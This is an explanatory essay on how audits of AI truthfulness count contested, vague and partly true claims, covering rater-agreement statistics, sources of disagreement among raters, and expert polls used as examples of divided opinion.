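# Contested, vague and partly true claims in audits of AI truthfulness

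## How an audit turns AI statements into a falsehood rate

A truthfulness audit measures how often an AI system's statements are false. An auditor collects answers from the system, splits them into single statements, asks people or other AI models to check each one, and reports the share that failed. Developers publish such figures when they release a model, and outside groups use them to compare different companies' systems.

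Most statements in an answer are easy to check against a reliable source, but some are not. Experts may disagree, a word such as "most" may have no sharp limit, or the statement may be only partly true. Careful people checking such statements against the same evidence can still reach different conclusions. An auditor who reports a single falsehood rate has to decide how to count these statements, and the decision matters more when the rate is only a few percent.

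### The steps of an audit

An audit begins with a sample of questions, which determines what the falsehood rate describes. *NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), an audit of AI answers about politics and current events, put 3,135 prompts to four systems and collected about 12,500 answers. Nearly half of the prompts came from Reddit, social media and forums. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026), a safety report on a new model, deliberately used prompts that were likely to produce errors, including conversations that users had flagged as wrong. OpenAI warned that the resulting rates do not describe everyday use.

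The auditor then extracts claims from each answer. A claim is a single checkable statement, so "it will rain in New York and stay dry in San Francisco" contains two. Wilde and colleagues had a model list every checkable statement and kept those that passed four tests: the claim had to stand on its own, be specific enough to verify, assert one thing, and keep the meaning it had in the answer. The last test matters for hedged statements, because dropping "it seems" makes a cautious statement sound certain. The four systems averaged between 11 and 19 claims per answer.

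Next, raters, who can be people or models, give each claim a verdict, such as true or false. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (Niwa, Yamada and colleagues, 2026), three professional annotators judged 1,913 claims from AI answers to questions about misleading stories on Japanese social media. All three used the same preselected web pages and recorded the passage they based each verdict on. The checking cost about $7.50 per claim, which helps explain why large audits use models as raters. For OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a language model with web access judged the claims, and people who independently judged the same claims reached the same verdict on 75% of them.

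Auditors then have to merge the verdicts on each claim into a single gold label, which they treat as correct. Niwa and colleagues let a verdict of "supported" or "refuted" override "not enough information", and decided between "supported" and "refuted" by majority. Two further annotators discussed the 2% of claims whose factual verdict this rule left open. Wilde and colleagues had a senior expert decide whenever specialists disagreed. They used the gold labels to calibrate and test an AI judge, which then rated the answers of all four systems. Under both procedures, a claim that the raters disagreed on gets the same kind of label as one they all agreed on.

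The last step is to calculate the falsehood rate, which is the share of sampled claims that the audit counts as false. The rate depends on which claims are included in the denominator. Niwa and colleagues ended with 929 supported claims, 250 refuted ones, 559 without enough evidence and 175 that nobody could evaluate, such as opinions. Refuted claims make up 21% of those with a definite verdict and 13% of the whole set. Some auditors also report the share of answers with at least one false claim, which is much higher. In *NewsBench*, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 had a false-claim rate of 4.30%, but 41.1% of its answers contained a false claim.

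Because the auditor checks only a sample, the rate has sampling error, and a different sample of questions would have given a somewhat different figure. If claims were independent, the standard error would be √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the rate and n the number of claims. For 40 false claims in 1,000, the standard error is 0.6 percentage points, and the usual 95% interval, about two standard errors each way, runs from 2.8% to 5.2%. Claims from one answer often share a mistaken premise, so the real error is larger, and a careful auditor estimates it by resampling whole answers. The interval accounts only for sampling error and assumes that every gold label is correct.

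### The 2021 proposal for truthfulness standards

*Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) proposes standards of truthfulness for AI systems, which this kind of measurement would support. Certification bodies would test a system before release, and adjudication bodies would rule on complaints afterwards. The standards would apply to what a system states. The paper also considers a test of honesty, under which a system may state only what it believes, but judges it insufficient alone because outsiders would struggle to establish an AI system's beliefs and training might reward a system for believing convenient falsehoods. The proposed standards require only "narrow" truthfulness, which means avoiding false statements, and don't prohibit misleading people with true ones.

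No system can avoid every error, so the standard targets negligent falsehoods. A statement is a negligent falsehood if it is unacceptably likely to be false and an AI system could feasibly have recognised this. Evaluators first judge how likely the statement is to be false, using everything known at the time of the evaluation. They then ask whether an AI system of that time should have recognised the problem from the information available when it made the statement. Evans and colleagues imagine a sales system that claims a hat blocks almost all ultraviolet light when it blocks only one band of it. The claim is negligent if almost all comparable systems would describe the hat more truthfully.

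One suggestion for controversial questions is to judge how confident the statement is. A flat assertion that a high minimum wage does not reduce employment could count as negligent, while the same view would pass if the system added that many people read the evidence differently. A question counts as settled, roughly, when the vast majority of those who investigate it thoroughly agree on the answer. For vague statements, such as "it will happen around 2pm", evaluators could give an accuracy score between 0 and 1 instead of a verdict. They would score ambiguous statements by weighting each meaning by the share of listeners who would understand it that way. "Mount Everest is the biggest mountain in the world" is true if "biggest" refers to height but false if it refers to volume, so it would score 0.8 if four in five listeners would think of height.

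Averaging accuracy scores can let many half-truths outweigh one clear lie. Ten statements with an accuracy of 0.5 add up to five units of inaccuracy, while an outright falsehood adds only one. Evans and colleagues noticed this problem and propose raising each statement's inaccuracy to a power, (1 − accuracy)^a. With a = 4, the ten half-truths together count for about 0.6 and the lie still counts for 1.

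*Truthful AI* lists three possible kinds of evaluator without choosing one: a small group of experts, a decentralised crowd on the model of Wikipedia or a prediction market, or AI systems working with people. Evans and colleagues ask that the evaluators hear evidence from the developer, explain at least some decisions in public and keep many judgements provisional. They worry that political interests could capture the evaluators, and they note that the questions on which powerful groups want a particular answer overlap heavily with those on which the evidence is ambiguous. This makes the confidence rule somewhat less appealing, because somebody must still decide which questions are open, and that decision will attract the same pressure as a verdict would.

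### Claims that careful raters label differently

The minimum-wage statement is a contested claim, meaning that qualified experts who know the same evidence disagree about it. One labour economist would mark it true and another false, even if neither has misread a study.

A vague claim contains a term with borderline cases. Wilde and colleagues found this example in their data: "Most states openly say the UN Security Council's structure has a serious legitimacy deficit". Two raters could compile the same list of governments and quotations and still disagree about whether the list is long enough for "most", or whether a diplomat's mild complaint counts as saying the deficit is "serious".

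A partly true claim mixes true and false parts, is only roughly right, or is accurate but misleads by omission. In another case from *NewsBench*, an AI system stated that "all restrictions" on Iran's missile programme had expired, when some remained. The experts marked the claim true, but the AI judge marked it false. A rater can accept the claim by judging its main point, but has to reject it if they read "all" literally.

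### Measuring agreement between raters

To find out how often such splits occur, auditors have several raters judge the same claims independently. *Inter-annotator Agreement*, a handbook chapter by Artstein (2017), explains the reasoning. There is no answer key for checking the verdicts, so the auditor checks whether different raters reproduce them. Reproducibility is necessary for the verdicts to be correct but does not guarantee it, since two raters can make the same mistake.

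Suppose that two raters each judge 100 claims, with these results:

| | Rater B: true | Rater B: false | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A: true | 90 | 3 | 93 |
| Rater A: false | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Total | 93 | 7 | 100 |

Raw agreement is the share of claims on which the raters gave the same verdict, here 94%. Each rater says "true" 93% of the time, so two raters who assigned labels at random in those proportions would both say "true" on 0.93 × 0.93 = 86.5% of claims and both say "false" on 0.07 × 0.07 = 0.5%. Chance agreement is therefore about 87%.

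Cohen's kappa is the share of the remaining room for agreement that the raters achieved:

κ = (raw agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.94 − 0.87) / (1 − 0.87) ≈ 0.54

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) defines alpha as 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement, where expected disagreement is calculated by pooling all the raters' verdicts. The pool here holds 186 "true" and 14 "false" verdicts. Two verdicts drawn from it at random would differ 13.1% of the time, whereas the raters differed on 6% of claims, so alpha is 1 − 0.06/0.131, again about 0.54. Alpha is practical because it works with any number of raters, can handle missing verdicts, and can treat "true" against "mostly true" as a smaller disagreement than "true" against "false". Researchers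 who label text commonly accept values above 0.8 as reliable, according to Artstein, and sometimes accept lower ones.

Kappa is only 0.54 despite 94% raw agreement because falsehoods are rare in the sample. If the raters instead agreed on 47 true claims and 47 false ones, with the same six splits, chance agreement would drop to 50% and kappa would rise to 0.88. If they agreed on 94 true claims and no false ones, with the six splits again three each way, raw agreement would still be 94%, but kappa would fall slightly below zero. That low value is informative because the two raters never picked out the same falsehood. In the original table, each rater called seven claims false, but only four of those were the same claims. Artstein gives a starker example, in which two annotators search for rare phrases in a text of 19,000 words and symbols. If each marked 200 of them with no overlap, they would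 still agree that 98% of the text contained nothing of interest.

Kappa can also understate agreement. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a study of AI harms described on social media, reports a kappa of 0.000 for some checks because one of two annotators gave every item the same label, although the two agreed on most items. According to a critique in *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet's Chance Agreement Model*, this can mislead because raters may say "true" nearly every time when nearly every claim is true, and the formula treats their agreement as chance. When falsehoods are rare, a reader learns more from the full table of counts than from any single coefficient.

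The fact-checking experts in *NewsBench* reached an alpha of 0.47 on the validation set and 0.39 on the test set. The rarity of false claims does not explain away this low agreement, because Wilde and colleagues built the test set so that a fifth of its claims were unsupported. If about a fifth of the experts' verdicts were "false", an alpha of 0.39 means that two experts differed on roughly one claim in five. Wilde and colleagues traced most of these differences to how strictly each expert applied the standard, as with "most states", and fewer to disagreement about the facts.

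### Small rates and disputed claims

In the worked case, the raters agree that four claims are false and dispute six. The falsehood rate is 4% if the auditor counts the disputed claims as true and 10%, two and a half times as high, if the auditor counts them as false, even though the raters agreed on 94% of the sample. In the balanced sample, the same six claims would move the rate from 47% to 53%, a much smaller relative change. A larger sample reduces sampling error but doesn't settle how to count disputed claims.

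Published falsehood rates are low enough for the treatment of doubtful claims to matter. *NewsBench* found false-claim rates from 0.85% to 4.30% across four systems. It counted a claim as false only if evidence clearly contradicted it, and counted ambiguous claims and legitimate disagreements as true. Counting those doubtful claims as false would have raised all four rates, and could have changed their order if some systems make more of them than others. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, at 3.07%, and xAI's Grok 4.3, at 3.62%, were only about half a percentage point apart.

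The gap between the error rate and the rate of disagreement over grading is even wider for GPT-5. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart from the system card, shows errors in 4.5% of claims for the version that reasons before it answers. People had disagreed with the grading model on 25% of the claims they checked, more than five times that rate. When OpenAI inspected these disagreements, it found that the grading model tended to catch real errors that people had missed, so some of the 25% was human error. The disagreement rate alone doesn't show how many cases were mistakes of this kind and how many were claims with no single right verdict.

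## Rater error, missing information and irreducible disagreement

Two raters can give a claim different verdicts because one of them made a mistake, such as misreading a date. Missing information can also cause disagreement, as when raters see different evidence or the instructions don't explain how to apply the labels. Irreducible disagreement is what remains when raters have the same evidence, clear instructions and time to correct their mistakes. An auditor who skips these steps will treat ordinary errors as differences of opinion.

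A single short claim can give rise to rater error, missing information and irreducible disagreement. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) discusses the statement "Lawson was first established in 1975". The Japanese company Lawson dates from 1975, but the brand goes back to an American dairy store of 1939. A rater who misreads the year in a source makes an error. A rater who has never heard of the dairy store lacks evidence, and one who cannot see the question the AI system was answering may not know which Lawson it meant. Two raters who know all of this could still disagree about whether "first established" refers to the start of the company or of the brand.

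### Irreducible relative to what

Whether a disagreement is irreducible depends on the question, the available evidence and the date. The dispute about Lawson ends if the auditor asks specifically when the Japanese company was founded. If raters may consult only a fixed set of web pages, as in the study by Niwa and colleagues, they may disagree about a claim that one more search would settle.

The date matters because evidence changes. SciFact, a dataset of scientific claims judged against research abstracts, includes the claim that ADHD medications do not increase the risk of serious cardiovascular events in young and middle-aged adults. Its gold label is "supported", and a 2011 study found no increase in serious acute events. According to Huang and colleagues, later studies with longer follow-up, including one from 2024, found a modest increase in cardiovascular disease. Raters who agreed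 in 2012 might now disagree about whether slower-developing disease counts as a "serious event".

New knowledge can also end a dispute. In *Judgment Sieve*, a study of how groups reach judgements, Chen and Zhang (2023) mention the criticism that uncertainty once thought irreducible can turn out to have a previously unknown cause. An auditor who reports irreducible disagreement should therefore record the exact question, the permitted sources and the date.

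### What a single round of verdicts leaves open

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, adapt a model from psychological testing that shows what an auditor has to observe, besides one set of verdicts, to find out why raters disagreed. They describe the tendency of rater i to label claim j correctly on occasion t as a sum:

tendency = μ_j + β_j + ρ_i + σ_ijt

Here μ is the claim's true label, β is how hard the claim is for everyone to judge, ρ is the rater's stable habits and σ is passing lapses. If a tired rater marks "Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth" true one day and false another, the change is due to σ. A rater without medical knowledge who twice marks "Vitamin D deficiency can increase the risk of bone fractures" false shows the effect of ρ.

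A second version of the model drops the assumption that all raters aim at the same true label. It replaces μ_j with μ_j + δ_ij, where δ is one rater's settled reading of one claim. Irreducible disagreement would show up in δ. Separating δ from σ requires the same person to judge the same claim more than once. The raters also have to judge many claims in common to separate δ from ρ, because a single claim can't distinguish a generally strict rater from one who objects only to that claim.

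Even an ideal design would not show that both sides of a stable split are right. Chew and colleagues point out that two raters may keep agreeing with each other because they use the same faulty shortcut or learned from the same training examples. A stable split may also be between specialists and novices. To find the cause, an auditor has to vary conditions such as the number of raters or the information they have, and see whether the disagreement shrinks.

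### More raters

If disagreement comes from random slips, collecting more verdicts should reveal one answer with errors scattered around it. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019) tested this in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences* using natural language inference, a task in which a rater reads one sentence and judges whether a second sentence is true given the first. They showed each of 500 sentence pairs from five existing datasets to 50 online workers, who answered on a slider from "definitely not true" to "definitely true". After they removed unreliable workers and pairs with too few usable ratings, 496 pairs remained, with an average of 39 ratings each.

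For each pair, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski set aside ten ratings and fitted two statistical models to the rest. One used a single bell curve, as expected if everyone were estimating the same answer with some noise, and the other allowed several. If a second curve reflected only chance, it should not help predict the ten ratings set aside. In about 20% of pairs, the second curve held more than a fifth of the weight, and where the models differed, the one with several curves generally predicted those ratings better. In one such pair, raters split over whether "swatting" something has to be forceful. Most pairs, however, had a single peak.

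Some disagreement therefore persists however many people vote, but that does not make it irreducible in the sense used here. The researchers gave workers little instruction because they wanted natural judgements, and workers had no chance to reconsider their answers. A rule about how much force "swat" implies might have merged the two clusters.

Raters can keep disagreeing about a question that has one right answer if they share a difficulty with it. *The Extraordinary Failure of Complement Coercion Crowdsourcing* (2020) concerns sentences such as "she began the book", in which the reader has to supply the missing activity. Raters kept disagreeing about what such sentences imply, although typically only one label was correct. The paper attributes this to the difficulty of imagining a scenario other than the first one that comes to mind. Adding more raters with the same difficulty would not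 have resolved the disagreement.

### A second judgement by the same person

Asking raters to review their own verdicts catches mistakes they can recognise. In *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024), four people labelled 500 sentence pairs and wrote a short reason for each label. At least a month later, they saw all the labels and reasons, including their own, without names and judged whether each reason made sense. A label counted as an error if the people who had given it rejected every reason they had written for it.

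In one pair, raters judged whether a newspaper insert can cost as much as $5, given that the price "might be as low as 5 or 6 cents". One rater first labelled this a contradiction because 5 cents is not $5, but withdrew the label on review, presumably because a low minimum price doesn't rule out a high maximum. Two of the other three raters still accepted the label.

On self-review, the raters upheld 88.6% of their label-and-reason pairs, yet 37.6% of the 500 items had at least one label that counted as an error. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, rose from 0.35 to 0.50 when Weber-Genzel and colleagues dropped the reasons rejected by the raters who wrote them. It reached 0.69 when they kept only reasons that at least two of the other three raters accepted, but that filter removes minority views by design. After the self-review, items still had 1.5 different labels on average, down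 from about 1.8. These figures don't indicate the error rate in ordinary data, because the researchers chose items on which earlier raters had disagreed.

Chew and colleagues reanalysed these judgements and concluded that the raters held several coherent readings and were not simply making errors in applying a shared one. When raters judged the labels, differences between the judges mattered about as much as differences between the items, and some pairs of raters consistently accepted each other's reasoning more than other pairs did. The evidence is limited because four raters can form only 16 combinations of labeller and judge. Also, if some judges are stricter than others, clearer instructions might reduce their disagreement.

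Consistency is also different from accuracy. Huang and colleagues recruited PhD students to check AI-written research reports in their own specialities and hid claims with known answers among the rest. Most of these were real sentences that the researchers had altered to make them false. Working alone, the students judged only 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly. Their accuracy rose to 90.9% after they reviewed the verdicts and evidence of three AI agents, one after another, so many of their original errors were repairable.

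When the students judged the remaining claims again about a month later, 92.7% of their verdicts matched their earlier ones. They could see the agents' verdicts and reasons this time, which may have helped them repeat their earlier verdicts. A clean test of self-consistency would hide both the earlier verdicts and any advice.

### Added context

In early evidence, giving raters more context did not reduce their disagreement, although it should help when the disagreement comes from missing information. In a second experiment, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski asked workers to compare single words, then sentences containing those words, then a whole paragraph with a sentence. The variance of the ratings rose from 0.34 to 0.41 to 0.56. Fatigue from reading longer texts could explain part of the rise. But the evidence for separate clusters of opinion was also stronger with sentences and paragraphs than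 with single words, and fatigue alone should scatter answers without forming clusters. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski suggest that people use the same default reading when they have little context, and that extra detail gives them more to interpret differently.

Chen and Zhang obtained better results by using different remedies for individual raters' uncertainty and for disagreement between raters. Their raters scored the similarity of word pairs and the toxicity of online comments in a way that captured both. For the tenth of items on which individuals were least sure, extra context reduced their uncertainty by 21.4% for word pairs and 25.7% for comments. For the tenth on which raters disagreed most, guidelines written after a group discussion reduced disagreement by 22.2% and 11.2% respectively, leaving most of it in place. Adding context to every item increased disagreement by 2.1% and 3.5%.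 Context helps a rater who does not know what a comment refers to, but raters who understand the comment and apply different standards need a clearer rule.

### Physicians' disagreement in HealthBench

In HealthBench, OpenAI's set of tests for medical AI, physicians grade AI responses to health conversations. Each case consists of a conversation, a response and one criterion, which each physician marks as met or not met. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these judgements, made by 186 physicians on 29,511 cases. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases.

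Borgohain and Mariathas then divided the variance of the grades, meaning how much they varied between "met" and "not met", among its possible sources:

| Source | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Which physician graded | 0.0043 | 2.4% |
| Which criterion applied | 0.0286 | 15.8% |
| Left over at the level of individual cases | 0.1477 | 81.8% |

Differences in physicians' overall strictness explain little of the disagreement. Seven physicians stood out as unusual graders, but removing their votes changed the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points. Medical specialty and the benchmark's topic categories did not account for the remaining disagreement either.

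The 81.8% is much larger than any plausible share of irreducible disagreement, partly because some of it is not disagreement. The statistical model has no term for the case itself, so if both physicians agree that one response meets a criterion and another fails it, the difference between those cases goes into the remainder. The published figures allow a rough correction. Two physicians grading the same case differed about 22% of the time, and for yes-or-no grades the variance within a case is half that figure, or 0.11. Subtracting the 0.004 that comes from general strictness leaves about 0.106 for other disagreement within cases. The other 0.042 of the remainder, more than a quarter of it, reflects differences between cases that both physicians recognised.

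The measured disagreement also includes each physician's own inconsistency, which can't be separated out because nobody graded the same case twice. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists read the same breast biopsies twice and repeated their own verdict in only 53% of cases of atypia, a borderline diagnosis. If physicians grading AI responses are nearly as inconsistent, a large part of the split verdicts would be lapses. Also, 94.1% of the cases had exactly two graders, and it is impossible to tell from a split between two people whether one of them made a mistake or a larger panel would also divide.

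A separate group of labels in HealthBench says more about causes. Physicians had agreed on tags for some conversations, recording whether they involved uncertainty and whether more information could have removed it. The tags cover 8,526 of the cases:

| Tag on the conversation | Cases | Physicians disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 2,730 | 13.2% |
| Genuine medical ambiguity only | 2,376 | 13.4% |
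| Missing context or ambiguous phrasing | 3,420 | 28.0% |

Physicians' odds of disagreeing were about two and a half times as high when a conversation had missing context or ambiguous phrasing, while genuine medical ambiguity made no detectable difference. This supports fixing information gaps first. But the tags for these features explain only about 3% of the variation in whether physicians disagreed, partly because they describe whole conversations rather than a specific response graded on a specific criterion. No one supplied the missing context and asked the physicians to grade again, so the conversations with gaps may also have been harder to grade in other ways.

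The result for medical ambiguity does not carry over to an audit of truthfulness, because the physicians judged whether a response met a criterion, not whether a claim was true. Two physicians can agree that a response properly admits doubt about a treatment while disagreeing about whether the treatment works. Criteria about hedging produced the least disagreement of the benchmark's seven groups, at 19.2%. In a truthfulness audit, the same two physicians would judge the claim "this treatment works", and their disagreement about the medicine would affect the verdict.

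### Re-examining old labels

Another test is to have people re-examine the evidence for claims whose gold labels are disputed. Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, applied it to 1,749 examples from 14 fact-checking datasets, each labelled for whether a document supports a statement. They used language models to find 344 examples where a model gave a well-argued verdict against the label. Two people then read the model's reasoning for each. Their first answers matched on only 52.4% of the examples, so they reviewed their disagreements to remove their own mistakes. In the end they found 117 wrong labels and 68 model errors, and judged the other 159 examples ambiguous.

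Much of that ambiguity came from missing information. In 38% of the ambiguous examples the document was incomplete or indirect, and in another 20% the verdict depended on outside knowledge, such as that the "Red Devils" are Manchester United. A rater who may use only the document cannot confirm what the nickname refers to, but a rater with a search engine can. About 30% were ambiguous because the wording was vague or had several meanings, and 10% because of rounding. After Seo and colleagues corrected the wrong labels and set the ambiguous examples aside, one small specialised model fell from second place to fifth in their comparison of fact-checking models.

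Those annotators knew they were reading a model's argument, which could have swayed them. Blind adjudication removes that risk by hiding where each verdict came from. Huang and colleagues used it on disputes between their AI fact-checking agent and the gold labels of older datasets. One of these was ExpertQA, in which experts rated sentences from AI answers to questions in their fields. The researchers took 100 sentences the experts had called definitely correct and 100 they had called definitely incorrect. The agent's verdict differed from the label on 90 of the 200.

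Fourteen of those 90 sentences, such as a suggestion that the user narrow down the question, made no checkable claim. The researchers drew 30 of the other 76 at random and gave them to experts who saw neither the original label nor the agent's verdict. The experts agreed with the agent on 28 and with the original label on two. In one of the 28, the original expert had accepted that an in-memory database does not save data to disk, but many such databases do. If the 30 are typical, about 71 of the 200 labels were wrong, even though the original experts had chosen the most certain ratings available. The true number could be lower, because the new experts could use search engines and AI tools, which may have led them to the agent's sources, and because ExpertQA contains no written reasons to support the original labels.

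SciFact does record the evidence for each verdict, which allowed a stricter test. The agent differed from the gold label on 29 of 188 claims. In 12 of these cases, the abstract did not support the label. For example, the claim that the gene CHEK2 "is not associated with breast cancer" was labelled as supported, but the abstract reported no convincing link for common variants of the gene and a possible link for a rare one. For the other 17 claims, experts compared the two sets of evidence and reasons without knowing which came from the dataset. They preferred the agent's case on four claims and the dataset's on six, and were not confident enough to decide the remaining seven.

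Huang and colleagues then estimated the agent's accuracy at 94.7% by assuming that all 17 claims would have divided in the same proportion as the ten that experts resolved. That assumption gives the seven undecided claims verdicts that no expert reached. These seven, 3.7% of the 188 claims, are the best candidates for irreducible disagreement in the sample. But an expert's lack of confidence may reflect the limits of that person's knowledge, and a specialist closer to the subject might settle some of them. Experts might also disagree about some of the 159 claims on which the agent and the label agreed, since nobody re-examined those.

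## Claims on which experts are divided

A claim is contested only if experts are divided about it. One expert's uncertainty is not enough, because a colleague may know something that would settle the matter. The experts on each side must be people an auditor would trust to judge the claim on their own.

Economists disagreed about the minimum wage in a 2015 poll by the Clark Center, part of the University of Chicago's business school, which regularly polls prominent economists on policy. The center asked a panel of 42 whether gradually raising the US federal minimum wage to $15 an hour by 2020 would make employment among low-wage workers "substantially lower" than it would be without the rise. The Washington Examiner's *Economists split on how $15 minimum wage hits jobs* reports that 26% agreed and 24% disagreed, and Chicago Booth, the business school, put the uncertain at nearly 40%. Five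 members did not answer, so the percentages correspond to 11 economists who agreed, 10 who disagreed and 16 who were unsure.

The economists' comments suggest several reasons for the split. Steven Kaplan, who strongly agreed, thought the rise would make entry-level jobs very expensive, while David Autor disagreed because he saw "no strong evidence" for such a bold prediction. Larry Samuelson pointed out that existing estimates came from small wage changes and gave little insight into such a large one. Richard Schmalensee expected employment to fall but did not find it at all clear that it would be "substantially lower". He doubted the size of the effect and perhaps also what "substantially" meant.

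In a later poll, taken during the COVID-19 pandemic, the Clark Center dropped "substantially" and asked whether a $15 minimum wage would lower employment "in many states". Bloomberg figures quoted by FEE, a free-market organisation, show that 45% agreed. Judith Chevalier remarked on the missing word in her answer, and David Cutler called "many" a tough word. New research and the pandemic may also have changed some minds, so the wording may not explain the whole increase. The Clark Center's *US Economic Experts Panel* defines two fixed terms that the centre has used since September 2022. An effect is "measurable" if its direction is clear and "substantial" if it is large enough to matter for the behaviour involved. An auditor can likewise split the claim into whether employment would fall and by how much, since experts may agree on the first part and disagree only on the second.

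### Controversy, conflicting sources and missing evidence

A claim can be controversial among the public without being contested among experts. The gold standard, under which a currency is worth a fixed weight of gold, has had political support in the United States, but the newspaper Dawn reported that 93% of the Chicago panel rejected the claim that it would improve price stability or employment. If an AI system says the gold standard would have those benefits, an auditor can mark the claim false despite the policy's political support.

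Sources can also conflict while experts agree. *CoVer* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for checking social media posts, describes a post claiming that a new study linked COVID-19 vaccines to a rise in excess deaths. A widely shared headline presented the study as vindicating opponents of vaccination, but the journal and epidemiologists explained that the study did not show that vaccines caused the rise. A search would return documents on both sides, even though the specialists agreed. Documents may also conflict over something other than whether a post is true. In the notes that users of X write to correct each other's posts, the most common conflict, at 33%, was over whether the post needed a note.

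Experts can also accept every published result and still disagree about how far to extend it. Economists, for example, may differ on whether findings about small wage rises apply to a very large one.

Experts tend to share the same uncertainty when evidence is missing. In May 2026, the Clark Center asked its US panel of economists whether AI would substantially raise unemployment in advanced countries over the next ten years. Weighted by confidence, almost two-thirds of responses were "uncertain", 9% agreed and 25% disagreed, according to the Clark Center's *AI, Jobs, and Education. What Next?*. "It is too early to know", wrote Aaron Edlin, a panelist. An auditor who counted only the responses that took a side would find nearly three to one against the claim and might mistake that for a consensus.

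The line between contested and unknown claims is not sharp. On the minimum wage, for example, more economists were unsure than held either view. Recording all three shares (for, against and unsure) helps because a 26–24 split with many undecided is a different state of knowledge from a 50–50 split with none undecided.

### The argument for giving no verdict

Some auditors would decline to rule on contested claims, for this reason:

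1. Experts who know the same evidence are divided about the claim.
2. The auditor has no better access to the truth than the experts.
3. Therefore the auditor may not call the claim false.

The same premises rule out calling the claim true, as *NewsBench* does by default for legitimate disagreements. The argument is sound only if both premises hold for the particular claim, and either can be false.

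The first premise depends on who counts as an expert. Chicago Booth's *Clark Center Panels* describes the members as senior faculty at the most elite research universities. They answer questions on topics from defence spending to Social Security, so many who voted on the minimum wage were not specialists in it. In the same year, the Employment Policies Institute surveyed a different group, 166 US-based economists. Of these, 76% expected a $15 minimum to reduce the number of jobs available, according to American Experiment's *72% of US based economists oppose a federal minimum wage of $15.00*. The Chicago panel was split, but comparing the two results can't show how much the choice of experts mattered, because the survey reported negative effects of any size and the panel voted on a substantial one.

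Auditors also can't easily establish that the experts know the same evidence. Neumark and Shirley begin a working paper on the minimum wage with economists' summaries of the research. Paul Krugman wrote that there was "just no evidence" that raising the wage reduces employment when it starts as low as America's, while another economist's summary described "considerable support" for the view that a minimum wage lowers employment. These economists may have weighed the same studies differently, or they may have relied on different ones. In the second case, their disagreement might shrink if each read what the other had read. An auditor can't tell which explanation is right from a poll that collects only votes and short comments, but could find out by giving both camps the same list of studies and asking them again.

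### How large a minority has to be

Almost any claim has some dissenters with credentials. In July 2025 the US Department of Energy released a report on climate change by a working group of five. Dessler and Kopp, in *Climate Experts’ Review of the DOE Climate Working Group Report*, objected that the report failed to represent the growing strength of the evidence for human-caused climate change and its dangers. If five authors were enough to make a claim contested, any government or company could remove an unwelcome claim from an audit by commissioning a report. But a rule that ignored all minorities would sometimes treat a false claim as settled, since a minority is sometimes right.

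Sharp dissent is rare on the Chicago panel, by one measure. The blog pstblog (2016) compared 7,024 votes with the median answer to each question, on a scale from "strongly disagree" through "uncertain" to "strongly agree". Half the votes matched the median, 44% were one step away, and 6% were further away. But this measure misses some divisions. On the $15 minimum wage, the median answer was "uncertain", so economists who agreed and economists who disagreed were each one step from it. Roger Gordon and Gordon Dahl, two economists who studied the panel's answers, found near-full consensus on questions with a large past literature. If that holds more widely, auditors can expect contested claims mainly where there is little research or conditions are new.

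Does a 90–10 split count as a division? Simple probability suggests that it shouldn't, but the calculation proves too much. Suppose that each of ten experts has a 70% chance of judging a claim correctly, that they judge independently, and that the claim was as likely to be true as false beforehand. The odds in favour of the majority are then

(0.7 / 0.3)^(majority − minority)

A nine-to-one split gives odds of about 880 to 1, and a six-to-four split gives about 5 to 1. With a hundred such experts, even a 55 to 45 split would give odds of almost 5,000 to 1, and hardly any claim would remain open. That is too much confidence to draw from a near-even vote. The formula overstates the odds because experts read the same studies, learn from the same teachers and listen to each other, so they tend to make the same mistakes. The philosopher Alvin Goldman argued in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?*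 (2001) that additional experts add weight to a view only to the extent that they reached it independently.

There is no set percentage of expert disagreement at which a claim becomes contested. The "vast majority" test proposed by Evans and colleagues would treat most claims on which experts split 90–10 as settled. An auditor who adopts this test still has to choose a percentage, and should do so before seeing which AI system's claims it affects.

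### Disagreement between equals

The second premise, that the auditor has no better access to the truth, leads to a philosophical debate about how disagreement should affect a person's confidence. Two people are epistemic peers on a question if they have the same evidence and are equally good at assessing it. In *Epistemology of Disagreement* (2007), David Christensen imagines two friends who split a restaurant bill in their heads. They have been equally reliable in the past, but one arrives at $43 each and the other at $45. Christensen argues that both should become much less confident in their answers. Adam Elga defends a similar position, the equal weight view, in *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007). He argues that if you thought beforehand that your friend was as likely as you to be right in any dispute, you can't treat the dispute as a sign that your friend is wrong.

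Thomas Kelly objected in *The Epistemic Significance of Disagreement* (2005) that this overlooks the original evidence. If one friend added correctly, the figures on the bill support that friend's answer despite the other's mistake. Kelly later accepted that a peer's contrary opinion is also some evidence, to be weighed with the rest.

An auditor is usually not a peer of either camp and has to judge the dispute from outside. On the equal weight view, an outsider facing two evenly matched camps should suspend judgement. On Kelly's view, one camp may have read the evidence correctly, but to act on that the auditor would have to work out which, and normally lacks the expertise to do so. In practice, both views favour withholding a verdict when the experts are evenly matched and the auditor knows nothing more about them.

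Sometimes the auditor does know more. Goldman suggests that a novice can compare experts' track records, look for interests that might bias them, consult other experts' opinions of them, and watch how each side answers the other's arguments. An auditor may also know that a journal later retracted the main study on one side, or that a forecast has already failed. The second premise is then false, and the auditor should give a verdict. Hindsight doesn't help with the 2015 question about the minimum wage, because the rise never took place, and the federal minimum was still $7.25 when the Clark Center ran its later poll.

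### The claim and the confidence behind it

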